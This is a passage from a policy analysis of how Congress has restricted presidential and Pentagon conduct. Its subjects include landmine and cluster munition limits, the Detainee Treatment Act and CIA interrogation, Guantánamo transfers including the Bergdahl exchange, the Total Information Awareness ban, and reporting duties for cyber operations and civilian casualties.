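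The halt might not have changed much in practice. The Kosovo war of March to June 1999 fell within the year the halt would have covered. The Institute for Policy Studies notes that American forces did not use their mixed mines there, even though stopping enemy tanks was an important concern.

### Presidents set the rules instead

Since 1998 the limits on American use of mines have come from treaty commitments and presidential policy. Clinton had already imposed one limit in May 1996, three months after signing section 580. In *Senate Executive Report 106-2*, a Senate committee later called it a unilateral moratorium on most types of anti-personnel mine. It covered "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous until someone clears them or they decay. Non-persistent mines destroy themselves after a set time, and if that fails, they are designed to go dead when the battery runs out.

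In May 1998, the month Cohen and Shelton asked for relief, National Security Adviser Sandy Berger wrote to Leahy with a new promise that the United States would stop using the mines outside Korea by 2003 and sign the Ottawa treaty by 2006 if it found alternatives. The timing suggests that Leahy was giving up a binding one-year halt in exchange for a presidential promise. If so, he made a poor trade, because the next president dropped the promise.

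| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | Persistent mines only in Korea. Non-persistent mines anywhere. |
| 1998 | Clinton | No use outside Korea after 2003. Sign the Ottawa treaty by 2006 if alternatives are ready. |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Persistent mines only in Korea until 2010, then nowhere. Non-persistent mines anywhere. |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside Korea and no new mines. |
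| 2020 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere, if a regional commander approves. |
| 2022 | Biden | No use outside Korea. No production or exports. |
| 2025 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere, if a regional commander approves. |

The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* counted seven statements of landmine policy since 1996, even before the latest change. Congress played some part in this policy, but did not always favor restraint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024), senior members of four committees wrote to the administration in September 2022 to express concern about Biden's new limits. They asked for ten-year projections of mine stocks and costs, and for the military's view of what eliminating the mines would do.

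On November 20, 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would send non-persistent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the reason was that Russia was attacking with soldiers on foot to prepare the way for armored vehicles. A second batch followed twelve days later. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov 2024) describes the decision as a change to the administration's policy against such transfers. Officials defended it as a limited exception to that policy, not as a waiver of Leahy's moratorium. It is unclear whether Congress had kept the moratorium in force until then.

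Hegseth went further in a memo that the Department of War (2025) issued on December 2, 2025. President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy, and Hegseth ordered a review to produce a new one within 90 days. Until Hegseth signs it, an interim policy applies:

- Regional commanders may approve non-persistent mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", with no set geographic limits.
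- Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days of being laid and have a backup that deactivates it.
- The services may dispose only of mines that are inoperable or unsafe.
- The department will not seek to transfer mines except as U.S. law provides.

A commander who approves the use of mines must notify Hegseth "as soon as practicable". The policy does not require anyone to tell Congress.

Some press coverage of the memo confused policy with law. Only presidents had limited the use of mines outside Korea, which is why one memo could remove the limit. But a Washington Post story, published in the Daily Herald as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, attributes the limit to "domestic legislation". The story also reports that Trump rescinded the program that helps other countries clear mines, but he rescinded a Biden memorandum with the program's name in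 its title. Hegseth told officials to consult the State Department about the program itself.

The 90 days ended in early March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) still asked what the current policy was. *Understanding Landmines* (2026), by the Quaker lobbying organization FCNL, states that the United States has no ban on using anti-personnel mines.

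Human Rights Watch wrote because images from Iran in March 2026 showed American BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines near villages. The mines appeared to come from Gator, a system that drops anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines together from aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the images showed no sign of anti-personnel mines, and that the United States was last known to have used scatterable anti-tank mines in a conflict during the Gulf War. If the reports are right, American forces used one of the air-dropped systems that section 580 would have barred.

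The Iran reports stand out because American forces have not widely used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War. The military had also destroyed 3.3 million persistent mines by early 1999, according to the State Department's *Anti-Personnel Landmines (APL) U.S. Policy* (1999). No statute required the restraint or the destruction. The campaign against mines, which included Leahy's laws, probably contributed, but American forces also spent most of those years fighting enemies who had few tanks and were not mounting invasions. The military still had about three million anti-personnel mines in 2022.

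### Cluster munitions and the one-percent rule

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives. Some of these fail to go off and remain on the ground, where they injure people much as landmines do. In September 2006, Leahy and Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have barred money for using, selling or transferring cluster munitions unless the military's rules kept them away from places where civilians gather. The Senate rejected it 70 to 30.

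The next year the sponsors dropped the limit on American use, and Congress passed the rest in a stricter form. The omnibus spending law of December 2007 barred the government from selling, transferring or licensing the export of cluster munitions unless no more than one percent of their explosives would fail to detonate. The buyer also had to agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets and never where civilians were known to be present. Congress renewed the clause every year, almost always in the law that funds foreign aid.

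The rule blocked the export of nearly every cluster munition in the American arsenal. The main exception was the CBU-105, a bomb that releases submunitions with sensors to find vehicles. The United States sold it to several countries, including Saudi Arabia, which used it in Yemen. Researchers there found unexploded submunitions, so the one-percent failure rate from American tests may not have held in combat. The Obama administration stopped deliveries to Saudi Arabia in 2016, and the manufacturer announced the end of production a few months later.

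The Pentagon adopted the same standard for its own forces. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the services to stop using cluster munitions that failed more than one percent of the time by the end of 2018. The department dropped that deadline in November 2017, about a year before it arrived, because it did not have enough replacements. Officials had also removed the limit in section 580 shortly before it applied, though they had three years' notice then rather than ten.

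In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells that exceeded the one-percent limit on failure rates. The Pentagon chose shells with a tested failure rate of up to 2.35 percent. The limit had no waiver of its own, so Biden relied on section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which lets a president give aid despite other legal restrictions if it is important to American security. The president must first consult the relevant committees and give them a written justification. The administration argued that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and that Russia was already firing cluster munitions with much higher failure rates. Within a week the House rejected an amendment to block the transfers, 147 to 276.

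This was an open use of a legal power, unlike the secret supply of the Contras. But it showed that even if Congress leaves a waiver out of a clause, an older, general waiver can still override the clause unless its text explicitly rules that out.

### Why the export limits lasted longer

The limits on exports barely affected the American military. Mine manufacturers had little reason to lobby over ten licenses in ten years, and no American war plan depended on selling mines abroad. Section 580 limited the use of mines, which gave the Joint Chiefs a specific loss to describe, and 17,000 troops is an easy number to remember. Senators who vote against use may have to explain the deaths of American soldiers, a risk they don't face when they vote to deny a weapon to a foreign army.

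Presidents were also less likely to resist export limits, which do not restrict how commanders fight. In January 1997 Clinton announced that the United States would observe a permanent ban on exporting the mines, so for several years the law and the president's policy matched. The timing also helped, because the export moratorium applied from the day Bush signed it and ending it early would have required a new law. Section 580, by contrast, gave the military three years to adjust, part of which it spent asking for repeal.

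The export limits were not especially strong, though. They lasted only until a country the United States badly wanted to arm needed the weapons. That country was Ukraine, and Biden sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and mines in 2024.

Natalie Nunn, a lawyer specializing in the laws of war, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that limits on a weapon already "woven into defence planning" come slowly and are easy to reverse. She contrasts such weapons with blinding lasers, which countries banned in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. The repeal of section 580 fits this pattern closely, as do the recent decisions by several European countries to leave the Ottawa treaty out of fear of Russia.

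But blinding lasers were easy to give up because few armies had much use for them, and that may explain the ban's success as well as its timing does. Armies have also given up weapons they already had. The United States included chemical weapons in its plans for a war in Europe, and Congress still ordered the old stockpile destroyed, although the same bargain allowed new ones.

Nunn's claim may hold only in a narrower form. Persistent mines were also part of the plan for Korea, yet every president since Clinton has kept limits on them, and Hegseth's memo still forbids American forces to use them. The military could accept those limits because it had non-persistent mines as a substitute. In 1998 it had nothing ready to replace the non-persistent mines, and in 2017 it didn't have enough cluster munitions that met the one-percent standard. The lack of a substitute seems to have mattered more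 than the weapon's place in the plan, although these cases are too few to settle the point. The 1998 act that repealed the halt also authorized research into alternatives to landmines.

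## Interrogation and detainee transfers, 2004–2016

The landmine halt failed partly because the Joint Chiefs could say exactly what they would lose. In 2005 Congress avoided that kind of objection. Instead of writing its own interrogation rules, it made binding a manual that the Army had written for its soldiers. The Army could hardly call its own manual unworkable, but it could still rewrite it. Congress also limited the president's power to move prisoners out of the U.S. prison at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, and in 2014 the Obama administration openly broke one of those limits.

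### Abu Ghraib and the claim that Congress had no say

In April 2004 news organizations published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. The Pentagon had already approved harsh methods for other prisoners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Interrogation of Detainees*, in December 2002 the Pentagon allowed interrogators to hood suspected members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, strip them, make them stand for up to four hours and frighten them with dogs. It withdrew most of these methods early in 2003 after criticism inside the military.

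Torture by American officials abroad had been a crime since 1994. In June 2004, the Los Angeles Times article *Lawyers Ascribed Broad Power to Bush on Torture* reported that government lawyers had nevertheless concluded that the law did not apply to interrogations under the president's wartime command. The argument came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In five opinions from 2002 and 2003, the office said Congress had no role in regulating the detention, interrogation, trial or transfer of captured fighters. Its lawyers wrote that Congress could no more "regulate the President's ability to detain and interrogate enemy combatants" than it could direct troops on a battlefield. Opponents of nuclear limits make much the same comparison. If the office had been right, no statute on interrogation could have bound a wartime president.

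The Office of Legal Counsel withdrew one of the two opinions on interrogation in December 2004 and the other in February 2005. On January 15, 2009, five days before President George W. Bush left office, its *Status of Certain OLC Opinions* (2009) disowned the broader claim, calling it "not sustainable". The paper accepted that Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces would support a statute on the treatment of military prisoners. It added that an otherwise valid law might be unconstitutional if applying it stopped a president from doing the job. The paper concerned prisoners, not weapons, but Congress would cite the same power to defend a rule on how soldiers may use a weapon.

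### The McCain amendment

Captain Ian Fishback, who had served in Afghanistan and Iraq, spent 17 months asking his superiors what standards applied to prisoners and got no answer. He wrote to Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam. McCain described the letter to the Senate on October 5, 2005 (*Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2006*, Congressional Record, 2005). McCain wanted to limit military interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual and to forbid cruel treatment by anyone in the government. Senate leaders had pulled the defense authorization bill (NDAA) from the floor, apparently because of the dispute over detainees, so he attached both rules to the defense appropriations bill.

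Twenty-eight retired officers and former prisoners of war, including a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported McCain's amendment. They argued that the prisoner abuse scandal would not have happened if troops had followed the manual. Ted Stevens, the senator who had helped negotiate Boland II two decades earlier, opposed the amendment. He said terrorists trained themselves to resist known methods, so interrogators needed flexibility. He also predicted that American units working in teams with foreign forces would get around the rule by making sure the United States never had custody of the prisoners.

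The Senate adopted the amendment 90 to 9, with only Republicans opposed, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 249*. The White House had threatened a veto, and Vice President Dick Cheney had pressed senators to exempt the CIA, but 90 votes were far more than the Senate needed to override a veto. Congress then enacted the text twice, in the appropriations act that Bush signed on December 30 and in the NDAA he signed a week later. Although one copy was in a spending law, the rules did not lapse with the fiscal year because they restricted conduct, not spending.

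The *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005* had three provisions on interrogation:

- **The manual rule.** Nobody in the Defense Department's custody, or in one of its facilities, may undergo any interrogation technique "not authorized by and listed in" the Army manual. Prisoners held under criminal or immigration law are an exception.
- **The cruelty ban.** Nobody in the custody of any part of the U.S. government, anywhere in the world, may suffer "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment". The act defines this as treatment that the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution prohibit. Only a later law that specifically changes the ban can override it, so no president could set it aside with an older, general waiver like the one Biden used for cluster munitions.
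- **A legal defense for interrogators.** Americans who used officially approved methods on suspected terrorists can argue in court that they did not know the methods were unlawful, and that a reasonable person would not have known either. Relying on a lawyer's advice in good faith counts in their favor.

The third provision gave interrogators a defense to raise at trial, and Congress wrote that the section did not "provide immunity from prosecution". But in 2006 Congress extended the defense to war-crimes charges over conduct as far back as September 11, 2001, and required the government to provide or pay for interrogators' lawyers.

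The act set no criminal penalty of its own. Congress rewrote the War Crimes Act in 2006 to punish torture and some lesser cruelty, but not all the treatment that the 2005 ban forbids. Prisoners had little chance of enforcing the ban themselves, because another section restricted lawsuits from Guantánamo. Bush (2005) wrote in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense, Emergency Supplemental Appropriations* that the executive branch would read the act as creating no private right to sue. He also wrote that it would apply the detainee rules in a manner "consistent with the constitutional authority of the President" as commander in chief, but did not say what that would permit.

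### What the Army put in the manual

McCain told senators that his amendment would not set the manual "in stone" and that it "could be changed at any time". The Army was already preparing a new edition with a classified annex, so the Senate was voting for a rule whose next version it had not seen and the public might never see in full.

The new edition appeared on September 6, 2006. It banned eight practices by name, including waterboarding (simulated drowning), beatings, mock executions and the use of dogs. It listed 19 techniques that interrogators could use, three of them new and nearly all of them verbal. The Pentagon considered classifying parts of the new documents but decided to publish everything, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy. One technique was to keep a prisoner apart from others so that they could not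 coordinate their stories. Interrogators could not use it on lawful prisoners of war, and its rules guaranteed only four hours of continuous sleep a day.

The new edition also left out the old manual's ban on "abnormal sleep deprivation". Military interrogators still could not keep prisoners awake for days, because the act allowed only the techniques that the manual listed. A list of permitted methods was safer than a list of forbidden ones, since an interrogator could not exploit a gap in it.

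### A second rule for the CIA

The manual rule bound any interrogator who questioned a prisoner in military custody or in a military facility, including interrogators from other agencies (Suleman, 2020). But a CIA officer could question a prisoner at a CIA site without following the manual, and only the cruelty ban applied there.

On July 20, 2007, the Justice Department approved six "enhanced" CIA interrogation techniques as lawful under that ban. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the War Crimes Act, the Detainee Treatment Act* (2007) describes them. Interrogators could keep a prisoner awake for up to 96 hours at a time and replace meals with a liquid diet of at least 1,000 calories a day. They could also grab a prisoner's face or collar and slap the face or abdomen.

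The approval depended on the definition that Congress had borrowed from the Constitution. Courts ask whether official conduct "shocks the conscience", and the office reasoned that the answer varies with the government's purpose. The lawyers concluded that the conduct was not arbitrary, because preventing a terrorist attack was the strongest possible purpose and the CIA would use the techniques only on a few important prisoners, under medical supervision. Next they asked whether the conduct was outrageous by the standards of past American practice. The Army manual was evidence that it was, since it permitted nothing of the kind, but the lawyers set the manual aside because Congress had applied it only to prisoners held by the Defense Department. They thus used the gap in the first rule to argue for a loose reading of the second.

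They added that senior officials could accept a strict manual for the military because they could transfer important prisoners to the CIA. If so, the manual's strictness depended partly on that option.

Congress was partly responsible for this. In May 2005, seven months before the act, the office had approved the same six techniques under the treaty language that McCain later used for the ban. Congress then wrote that language into law without naming any forbidden acts. The lawyers also argued that Congress had passed the Military Commissions Act of 2006 partly so that the CIA program could continue, and by 2007 the CIA had briefed every member of the two intelligence committees on it.

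The 2005 act still seems to have slowed the CIA. The lawyers described its interrogators' experience with the techniques as predating the act, and the agency sought a new opinion before resuming. The CIA did resume, with a new list of techniques that did not include waterboarding. In letters of July 24 and August 23, 2007, the Office of Legal Counsel (2007) cleared the use of a technique on particular prisoners. The government removed the prisoners' names and the technique from the published copies. The last reported use of enhanced techniques was on November 8, 2007, nearly two years after Bush signed the act, according to a timeline from the television station KEYT. According to the 2007 opinion, the CIA had held 98 people in the program by that July and used enhanced techniques on 30 of them.

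### A veto, an order and a second law

Congress tried to close the gap with the FY2008 intelligence authorization bill, which would have applied the manual rule to the CIA and its contractors. Both chambers passed the bill, but Bush vetoed it on March 8, 2008. The White House had already said that such a rule would endanger Americans by undermining the CIA program. The House voted 225 to 188 to override, 51 votes short of two-thirds.

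Ten months later, on January 22, 2009, President Obama ordered every agency that questioned prisoners in an armed conflict to follow the Army manual, a requirement Congress had failed to enact. He also forbade officials to rely on the interrogation opinions that the Justice Department had issued under Bush. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2009) withdrew the 2007 opinion. In August a task force from several agencies concluded unanimously that the manual and ordinary police methods were adequate. That undercut the argument that the CIA needed harsher methods, though the task force's members worked for a president who had already decided the question.

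Obama had revoked Bush's 2007 order on CIA interrogation, and the next president could have revoked Obama's order. In June 2015 McCain and Dianne Feinstein proposed an amendment to make the change permanent. Feinstein told the Senate that it extended what Congress had done in 2005, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate adopted the amendment 78 to 21, according to the news site IVN, and it became section 1045 of the NDAA for FY2016, *Public Law 114–92* (2015).

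| Measure | Whose prisoners it covered | Standard | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 manual rule | The Defense Department's | Only methods listed in the Army manual | The Pentagon, by rewriting the manual |
| 2005 cruelty ban | The whole government's | No treatment that the Constitution would forbid | Executive branch lawyers, by interpretation |
| 2008 bill | Intelligence agencies' | Only methods listed in the manual | Vetoed |
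| 2009 order | The whole government's, in armed conflict | The manual, with an exception for federal law enforcement | Any president, by a new order |
| 2015 law | The whole government's, in armed conflict | The manual, with the same exception | The Pentagon, within limits, or Congress |

The exception covers the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal law enforcement, which have their own rules for questioning suspects. The 2015 law also gave the International Committee of the Red Cross prompt access to anyone the government holds in an armed conflict, which makes secret prisons harder to run.

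### Who controls a borrowed rule

When Congress writes an agency's document into law, it can adopt a fixed version or allow the agency's later revisions to take effect. Fixing the version keeps control in Congress, but soldiers' rules become outdated. Allowing revisions keeps the rules current but lets the agency rewrite the law that binds it. In 2005 Congress allowed later revisions and set no conditions on them.

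In 2015 Congress attached conditions to the Army's interrogation manual. The binding text is the version in force that November "or any similar successor". The defense secretary must review it with the attorney general, the FBI director and the director of national intelligence to make sure that it meets the country's legal obligations and that its methods "do not involve the use or threat of force". The whole manual must stay public, and the Pentagon must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect, so a classified annex like the one planned in 2005 would now be illegal.

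The Pentagon still writes the text, and Congress did not require its own approval for changes. After the *Chadha* ruling, Congress could veto a change only by passing a new law. Thirty days is enough time for a hearing and a public dispute, but rarely for passing a statute. Nobody defined the term "similar". The first review could come "not sooner than" three years after the law passed, which sets an earliest date but no deadline. Later reviews follow every three years.

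Army Times' *Army interrogation manual still leaves opening for torture, advocates warn* (2021) describes a letter in which advocates asked Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to ban the CIA's old techniques by name. They knew of no current abuse, but feared that a future administration would "lawyer around" the manual in a crisis. The 2007 opinion makes that fear reasonable, though the list of permitted techniques and the ban on force leave much less room for this than the phrase "shocks the conscience" did. A law that borrowed Directive 3000.09, as some members of Congress have proposed, would need similar conditions.

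### What changed in the interrogation room

The Pentagon rewrote its interrogation manual to comply with the 2005 act, but how much the act changed behavior is harder to judge, because the Pentagon had already withdrawn most of its harsh methods in 2003 and Abu Ghraib had embarrassed it into reform. In June 2006 the Supreme Court also ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which forbids cruel treatment, protected al-Qaeda prisoners. The act mainly gave soldiers the single standard for treating prisoners that Fishback had asked for.

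The 2009 presidential order mattered more for the CIA than any statute. The agency had stopped holding prisoners in April 2008, so the 2015 law prohibited practices that no one in the government was using by then.

Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding and worse, which the law banned, and after taking office he said that torture worked. He also said he would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed. There has been no report that the CIA resumed the techniques. Mattis deserves some of the credit, as does the agency's own reluctance to repeat the experience. But if the 2009 order had been the only restriction, Trump could have changed the policy by signing a new one. Under the 2015 law, he needed either an act of Congress or a public revision of the manual, which could not involve force. The provision remains in Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

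The evasion before 2009 differed from Iran–Contra because the CIA sought the Justice Department's approval for its techniques. However, in 2004 the agency's inspector general concluded that CIA agents and contractors had used some techniques without authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service. That report was one reason Attorney General Eric Holder opened a review of some interrogations in August 2009, but he promised not to prosecute anyone who had followed the department's guidance in good faith. A secret legal opinion therefore protected interrogators who kept to it almost as well as immunity would have. The Congressional Research Service also found that the 2005 cruelty ban does not appear to stop officials from handing a prisoner to a country that would use cruel treatment, although other laws and treaties may.

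### Leaving Guantánamo

The United States began holding suspected terrorists at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in January 2002. In January 2009 President Obama ordered the prison closed within a year, but from 2011 Congress's yearly defense laws barred the government from moving the prisoners to the United States. The laws also barred sending most of them to another country unless the defense secretary first certified that the transfer met a list of conditions.

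One condition was that the receiving country had taken steps to "ensure" that the prisoner could not engage in terrorism. No official can honestly promise that about another person's future. Unlike the deliveries of nerve-gas canisters, this condition was impossible to verify. Almost no prisoners left under a certification until August 2013, even after Congress added a waiver.

Congress relaxed the test for transferring Guantánamo detainees in the NDAA for FY2014. Section 1035 let the defense secretary transfer a prisoner who was no longer a threat, or one whose risk the government could "substantially mitigate" if the transfer served national security. The prison held 155 men at the start of 2014 and 41 when Obama left office in January 2017. The new wording explains only part of the drop, because Obama also pushed harder for transfers.

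Section 1035 kept one firm procedural rule, which required the secretary to notify eight congressional committees at least 30 days before a transfer and explain the reasons. Section 8111 of the defense appropriations act for 2014 barred the use of that act's funds to transfer any Guantánamo prisoner to another country "except in accordance with section 1035", so using those funds for a transfer without the required notice was also a spending violation.

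When Obama signed the NDAA in December 2013, he objected that section 1035 would violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances" and said the executive branch had to be able to act swiftly when negotiating detainee transfers. He acted on this objection five months later.

### The Bergdahl exchange

On May 31, 2014, the United States sent five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier the Taliban had held since 2009. Congressional leaders learned of the exchange by telephone that day and the next. The defense secretary's letters to the committees were dated May 31 but arrived on June 2.

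Senate Republicans asked GAO for a ruling, which it published as *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014). Among other defenses, the Pentagon argued that section 1035 made a transfer lawful once the secretary had judged the risk acceptable, even if the Pentagon skipped the notice. GAO answered that section 8111 required compliance with all of section 1035, and that the Pentagon's reading would make the notice requirement meaningless.

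The Pentagon also relied on a 1976 GAO opinion, which had allowed rescues of Americans from South Vietnam and Cambodia despite the ban on paying for combat there. GAO replied that the earlier opinion dealt with whether a rescue counted as combat, while this dispute was about notice.

Finally, the Pentagon argued that waiting 30 days would have unconstitutionally interfered with the president's duty to protect American lives and troops. GAO declined to rule on this argument because it does not judge whether statutes are constitutional.

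GAO found that the Pentagon had violated section 8111. By spending $988,400 on a transfer that the section barred, the Pentagon had also violated the Antideficiency Act, and GAO told it to report that violation.

The Pentagon's spokesman disputed the ruling, saying that the exchange was lawful and that the Justice Department agreed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer*. That made prosecution very unlikely, since the Justice Department would have had to bring the case. The House passed a resolution condemning the failure to notify Congress, but no official lost a job or faced charges over it. Congress brought back the certification requirement in the NDAA for FY2016, the same law that extended the Army manual to the CIA.

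Other agencies sometimes admit such violations. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* for FY2025 include a report from the Labor Department, which spent $498,095 in 2017 without giving Congress the advance notice that the law required. The department took seven years to report the violation. The case did not involve a president's constitutional powers.

The notice rule seems to have worked for ordinary transfers, when a month's delay did little harm. It failed in a secret negotiation that members of Congress would probably have tried to stop if they had known. Obama broke the rule openly, as he had warned, but the exchange still went ahead, and Congress was left with a ruling it could not enforce. The dispute over his argument continued after he left office. Deeks and Waxman note that the Trump administration also took the position that some limits on transfers might be unconstitutional.

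The ban on bringing prisoners to the United States held better than the notice requirement, even though Obama wanted much more to end the ban. He could not close Guantánamo without moving some of the prisoners to American soil, and in 2016 he sent Congress a plan for doing so. Congress refused, Obama never moved them in defiance of the law, and the prison was still open when he left office. A prisoner exchange takes a day and one aircraft, but a prison on the mainland would have needed a building, guards and a budget for years, and Congress could have cut off the money at any point.

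## Data mining, cyber weapons and air strikes: program bans and reporting duties, 2002–2021

Denying funds stops software less effectively than it stops a new prison, because an agency can continue a cancelled software program under a new contract and name. Something like that happened after Congress cut off funding for a Pentagon data-mining program in 2003. For cyber weapons and air strikes, Congress has mostly required reports on what the military did.

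### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range research, opened an office to develop tools for predicting terrorist attacks. John Poindexter, the former national security adviser who had destroyed a presidential finding during Iran–Contra, headed it. The office's central project was Total Information Awareness (TIA). Under TIA, analysts would imagine an attack, work out what preparations it required, and search financial, travel and communications records for people making them.

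Critics feared a government file on every American, and some people also doubted that the system could work. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* gives the example of a database of a million entries, 5,000 of them for terrorists. If the software caught 30 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 30 percent of everyone else, investigators would have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists. Some computer experts thought even this example was optimistic.

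The program's boundaries were hard to define. A Pentagon official put its cost at $10 million for FY2003, while privacy advocates put it at more than $100 million. The lower figure covered joining the pieces into one system, and the higher one covered the separate research projects that might supply those pieces. No statute mentioned any of these projects, because Congress funds DARPA through a broad research account.

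In February 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that the Senate had approved unanimously. It gave the defense secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence 90 days to send Congress a joint report on TIA's spending, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy. If they missed the deadline, TIA's funding would stop unless the president certified that the report was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The Pentagon also needed specific authorization and funding from Congress before deploying any part of TIA or giving it to another agency. This last requirement did not apply to military operations overseas or foreign intelligence work against non-Americans.

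DARPA finished the report on May 20, the last day allowed (Mark 2003, *Wyden Questions Pentagon’s TIA Report*). Wyden said he was still "deeply concerned". In July the House voted to limit only TIA's deployment, but the Senate wanted to end the research as well. Then members of Congress learned that Poindexter's office was also paying for a website where people could bet on terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August.

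The final clause, section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for FY2004, became law on September 30. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred money from "this or any other Act" for TIA, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The ban covered the program under both its names (the Pentagon had changed "Total" to "Terrorism"), any successor in any federal agency, and the components DARPA had developed. The negotiators also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately. Wyden said "the lights are out," according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

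### The exception in the classified annex

Section 8131 exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". The intelligence budget would pay for these tools, and a classified annex to the act described them. Agencies could use them only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-U.S. citizens.

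The negotiators also let DARPA keep several of the office's projects by declaring that these were not part of TIA. But DARPA's budget documents had listed at least two, a disease-monitoring project and a war-gaming project, among the pieces that TIA would combine.

The National Journal reported in February 2006 that two of TIA's most important parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). One was the prototype that tied the other tools together. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, had won a $19 million contract in 2002 to build it. After Congress cut the funding, an executive there wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the work would now be called "Basketball". Another employee reminded the staff to refer to TIA as terminated. The second part, a set of tools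 to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail".

The evidence that the work continued is good. The magazine had the emails, and a Pentagon document for FY2004 described Basketball in the same words as the original TIA contract. A company received $3.7 million for Topsail as late as October 2005, although an Air Force spokesman said by the time of the article that the program was being cancelled for lack of money.

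It is much less clear whether anyone broke the law. The exception may have authorized these very transfers, but the annex that would settle the question is secret. Section 8131 also did not contain "hereafter" or any similar word, so under the usual rule for appropriations the ban probably lapsed in September 2004, a year before the Topsail contract. There is also no evidence that the NSA used the tools in its warrantless eavesdropping on Americans, which the press had exposed two months before the article. The prototype had included technology to protect privacy, but this may have been dropped in the move.

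Wyden asked about the transfers at a Senate hearing that month. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, replied, "I'd like to answer in closed session." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and may already have known the answer.

The ban ended a DARPA office that had planned to spend about $169 million in FY2004, and no domestic system on the scale Poindexter wanted appeared under the TIA name, but the research continued. Unlike the Boland amendments, the ban covered every agency and every source of money, though Congress also allowed an exception that the public could not read.

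### Notice within 48 hours

Three sections of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, require the defense secretary to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of certain operations and weapons.

| Section | What Congress must learn about | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 130f | Sensitive military operations, originally lethal or capture missions outside declared war zones | In writing, within 48 hours after the operation |
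| 395 | Sensitive military cyber operations | In writing, within 48 hours after the operation |
| 396 | Legal reviews of cyber weapons | Combined results every quarter |
| 396 | Use of an approved cyber weapon | In writing, within 48 hours after use |

Section 130f only required the secretary to report "promptly" until Congress added the 48-hour limit in 2016 (*Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, 2016). Congress created the cyber reporting duties in December 2017. All the 48-hour deadlines run from the event, so Congress learns about an operation too late to prevent it.

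Section 395 requires a report when an operation meets two conditions. The target must be a terrorist organization or a country that the United States is not fighting, or not fighting openly, and the operation must carry a medium or high risk of at least one of several outcomes, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. The Pentagon estimates those risks itself. If an officer rates them all as low, the operation need not be reported unless the secretary decides to report it anyway.

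Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not cover some cyber operations that precede a conventional attack, such as gaining access to an enemy network. A separate law partly fills this gap by requiring quarterly briefings on all military activity in cyberspace, including clandestine operations.

Section 396 is the closer model for an autonomous weapon because it covers a kind of weapon, not just a kind of mission. The Pentagon already reviews whether new weapons are lawful, and this section requires it to share the results for cyber weapons with Congress. But the Pentagon need only send "aggregated results", which could mean totals without the reasoning. Read literally, the duty to report a cyber weapon's use within 48 hours applies only if a military department has approved the weapon as lawful, so using an unapproved one would not trigger it.

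Both cyber sections exempt covert actions, which the president reports to the intelligence committees under the separate rules on findings. The line between covert actions and the operations these sections cover is not always clear, and DeVine (2022) warns in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* that this can leave Congress unsure which committees should oversee an operation. Most of the notices are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they arrive on time or whether anyone in Congress acts on them.

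### Counting civilian deaths

The yearly report on civilian casualties is easier to judge because the law makes it public. Section 1057 of the NDAA for FY2018 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress by May 1 how many civilians its operations killed and injured in the previous year. The Pentagon must publish an unclassified version at the same time, unless the secretary certifies that doing so would threaten national security. Congress set the duty to expire after five years but has since extended it.

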